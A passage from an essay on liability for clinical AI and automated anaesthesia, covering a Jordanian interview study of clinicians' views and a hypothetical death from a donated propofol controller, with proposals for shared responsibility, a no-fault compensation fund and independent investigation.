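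*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians at eight institutions between November 2025 and February 2026. None knew of any Jordanian law on who approves clinical AI or who is liable when it causes harm. A psychiatrist thought he would probably be liable if he followed bad advice, but could not say whether the hospital or the software company would be too, and said this made every decision with AI feel "like standing on sand".

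A cardiologist expected that if he rejected the program's advice and the patient did badly, people would ask why he had not followed it, but that if he followed wrong advice, he would still be responsible as the professional. The American mock jurors judged radiologists in much the same way, so his fear is not limited to countries without specific rules.

An intensive-care nurse said she would find it hard to tell a doctor that the AI behind his order might be wrong. "Nurses carry risk but not authority," she said. This problem matters more with machines at the bedside, because in a hospital that ran an automated pump without an anaesthetist, a nurse might be the one to hear the alarm. A written rule letting any staff member stop the machine would help, provided managers defended those who used it.

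Many participants said that without clear rules they would fall back on conventional practice, whatever the program advised. Doing so would protect patients from the program's mistakes, but they would also miss out when its advice was better than conventional practice. Several wanted the law to divide responsibility between developers, institutions and clinicians, and to protect clinicians who used validated tools in good faith.

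The study records what clinicians believe, and a Jordanian court might decide differently. Jordan has had a general medical liability law since 2018, which a court could apply to a doctor who used AI. Many participants were also imagining future tools. Some worked on wards that still kept paper notes, while colleagues in private hospitals described working electronic records and interest in new software. If private hospitals adopt AI first, as Abu Assab and colleagues warn, it could widen the gap between richer and poorer patients in the same city.

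### Answering for harm without a regulator or an insurer

Suppose a charity donates a propofol controller to a district hospital in a country with no device regulator. Two years later the repair contract has lapsed and the battery no longer holds a charge. The power fails during an operation, the pump restarts at the wrong rate, and the patient dies.

The manufacturer is still accountable for the restart behaviour, since it designed the software and could have foreseen power cuts, but compensation may be hard to win. The new European liability rules apply to products placed on the EU market, so they would probably not cover a pump shipped directly to this hospital. The family might have to sue a foreign company under local law, without money for a lawyer or an expert.

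The charity should answer for its choice of hospital, because it knew, or should have asked, whether the hospital could replace a battery. Before delivery, the charity could promise electrodes, spare parts and a technician for a stated number of years, and agree to take the machine back if it could no longer provide them.

A health ministry without the staff to test devices can rely on another country's approval, but it must also adopt the conditions of that approval. The FDA approved Sedasys with a staffing requirement, so a ministry that dropped the requirement could not rely on the FDA's judgement.

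The hospital's director is accountable for keeping a machine with a dead battery in use, if staff had reported the fault and the hospital had another way to give anaesthesia. The nurse or medical officer who ran the pump owes the family an honest account of what happened. She deserves little blame if nobody had trained her for a power cut, and even less if refusing to use the machine would have meant cancelling an emergency operation.

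None of this compensates the family. A manufacturer or donor could pay into a compensation fund in advance. A contribution of $5 per operation, for example, would raise $100,000 over 20,000 operations. The fund could pay without proof of fault, so the family would not have to show which of the four parties caused the death.

Somebody outside the hospital should also investigate deaths and serious faults. A national anaesthesia society could do it, but Lu-Boettcher and McQueen cite a finding that only 39% of low- and middle-income countries had one. Elsewhere, a teaching hospital or a regional society could do it. The investigators would need a log they could read without the manufacturer's software or an internet connection. If they found a design fault, the manufacturer would have to warn other hospitals.
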